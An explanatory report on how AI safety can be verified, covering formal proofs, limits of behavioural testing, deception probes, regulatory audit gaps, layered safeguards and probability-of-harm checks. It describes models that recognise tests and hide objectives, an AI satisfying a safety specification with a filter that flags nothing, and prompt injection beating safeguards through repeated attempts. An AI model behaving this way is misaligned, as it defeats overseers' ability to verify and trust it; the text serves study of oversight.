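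In mathematics, people usually agree in advance on the statement to prove, and experts can read it to check that the computer proved the right thing. There is no agreed formal statement of what makes an AI system safe. Suppose a developer asks an AI to build an assistant and prove that it "never sends a message that its filter classes as dangerous". The AI could satisfy this with a filter that classes nothing as dangerous, and the proof would be correct. Tegmark and Omohundro want people to keep control of the specification and AI to help find what is missing from it.

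A better prover cannot validate the world model either. It can derive more consequences from a false assumption about a virus, but someone has to run an experiment to discover that the assumption is false. As proofs become easier to produce, regulators may also receive many more of them, each with its own assumptions to examine.

### What testing cannot rule out

Developers of general-purpose AI rely mostly on testing. They ask a model dangerous questions, set it tasks in simulated workplaces and hire people to try to make it misbehave. In the position paper *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (May 2026), Seth and Sankarapu argue that such tests cannot support some of the claims that regulators now want developers to make.

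They accept that tests work well for many purposes. A test can measure bias, and a single success shows that a model has a capability. It is harder to show that something is absent, such as a hidden objective, because a model that hides an objective during tests produces the same record as a model with no hidden objective.

Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a probability, makes this precise. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective. If such a model would be caught half the time and an innocent model always passes, then after a pass the probability is

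(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 5.3%.

If the model can always recognise the test and behave well, the 0.5 becomes 1 and the probability stays at 10%, however many tests the model passes. Real models are somewhere between these cases. They recognise many tests but not all, so testing provides some evidence. The auditor would need to know how often a deceptive model fails a test, which is hard to measure without deceptive models to study.

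Seth and Sankarapu also want auditors to look inside the models, with tools such as linear probes. A probe is a simple formula that uses a network's internal activity to estimate whether some property is present. In one study they cite, probes caught 95–99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. At those rates, if one response in a thousand were deceptive, a million responses would produce about 970 correct alarms and 9,990 false ones. Seth and Sankarapu agree that these methods are not yet mature enough to close the gap.

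Formal verification could in principle prove that a model has no hidden objective. But a hidden objective is much harder to write as a formula than the small changes to photographs in the 2026 verification contest, and language models are far larger than the networks in that contest.

### The evidence that official frameworks accept

Seth and Sankarapu compared 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks. For each, they estimated how much access to a model an outside auditor would need to verify its claims, and how much auditors can usually get. They call the difference the "audit gap". Their scale of access runs from observing the model's behaviour, through reading the developer's documents, to full access to the model's internals.

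All seven of the paper's main cases had a gap. The paper rates California's SB-53, a law on the most powerful models, as the worst. An earlier bill, SB-1047, would have required third-party safety assessments and imposed civil penalties. SB-53 kept the claims about catastrophic risk but relies on disclosure and incident reporting. The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk came out better, because auditors could close part of the gap with more access. Singapore's AI Verify did best, since many of its requirements break down into properties that tests can measure. These ratings are the paper's own judgements of what an outsider could verify, and a company may comply with a law without closing the gap.

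The *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) to the International AI Safety Report, a research review written by an international group of experts, describes similar practice. By November 2025, at least 12 companies had published safety frameworks describing the tests and precautions they plan to use as their models improve. Government frameworks focused on transparency and risk assessment. Three leading developers had strengthened the safeguards on new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help someone make biological weapons. They treated the lack of evidence of safety as a reason for caution, but still released the models.

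Developers combine several imperfect safeguards so that one may stop what another misses. Bengio and colleagues report that attackers who hide instructions in a model's input still succeed about half the time if they get ten attempts. If the attempts are independent, each succeeds only about 7% of the time, so a safeguard that blocks most single attempts can still fail against a persistent attacker. Adding safeguards helps most when they fail for different reasons. An attack that deceives the model may also deceive a monitor built from a similar model.

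A safety case, like the one that carmakers may have to submit for automated driving, can combine these kinds of evidence. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) includes formal methods as one of seven families of evidence, which also include test results, expert judgement and data from operation. A developer could prove that its model runs in a sealed part of a computer, test how often the model gives dangerous advice, and state which claim each result supports. Lee and colleagues warn that many applications depend on a model owned by another company, which may update it without notice. Such an update might invalidate the test results, though the proof of confinement would still hold.

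### Estimating the probability of harm

Yoshua Bengio's proposal lies between testing and proof. As Dalrymple and colleagues describe it, a neural network learns which theories of the world fit the available data and how probable each one is. If *T* is a theory and *D* the data, the network estimates *P*(*T* | *D*), the probability of the theory given the data. Before an AI agent takes an action *a*, a separate check could then estimate the probability of harm as

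*P*(harm | *a*, *D*) = the sum over all theories *T* of *P*(harm | *a*, *T*) × *P*(*T* | *D*).

Suppose an agent in a laboratory is set to mix two chemicals, and the limit on the probability of harm is one in a thousand. The network evaluates three theories.

| Theory | Probability of the theory | Probability of harm if it is true | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chemicals do not react | 0.90 | 0.0001 | 0.00009 |
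| They react slowly | 0.09 | 0.001 | 0.00009 |
| They explode when warm | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.005 |

The total is about 0.0052, or one in 190, so the check blocks the action. A system that used only the most probable theory would have estimated one in 10,000 and allowed it. Many machine-learning methods make this mistake in unfamiliar situations because they rely on a single explanation with high confidence.

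Dalrymple and colleagues place this approach at level 2 of their scale for world models, or level 4 if the model passes further checks. Calculating the probabilities exactly is usually impossible, so the network approximates them. The approximation should approach the right answer with more training, but training has to stop at some point. If the network gave the explosion theory a probability of 0.0001 instead of 0.01, the total would fall to 0.00023 and the check would wrongly approve the action. The same would happen if none of the theories included explosions.

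Unlike a test record, the estimate concerns the action the agent is about to take, and it doesn't depend on the agent's honesty. It still needs a definition of harm and a limit that somebody has the authority to set. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest training the network to prefer theories that people can inspect, for example by requiring that each one survive translation into plain language and back. An investigator who would otherwise find only the figure 0.00023 in the log could then see that the system had included an explosion among the possible outcomes but given it too little weight. The investigator could then ask the developer what data led to that.
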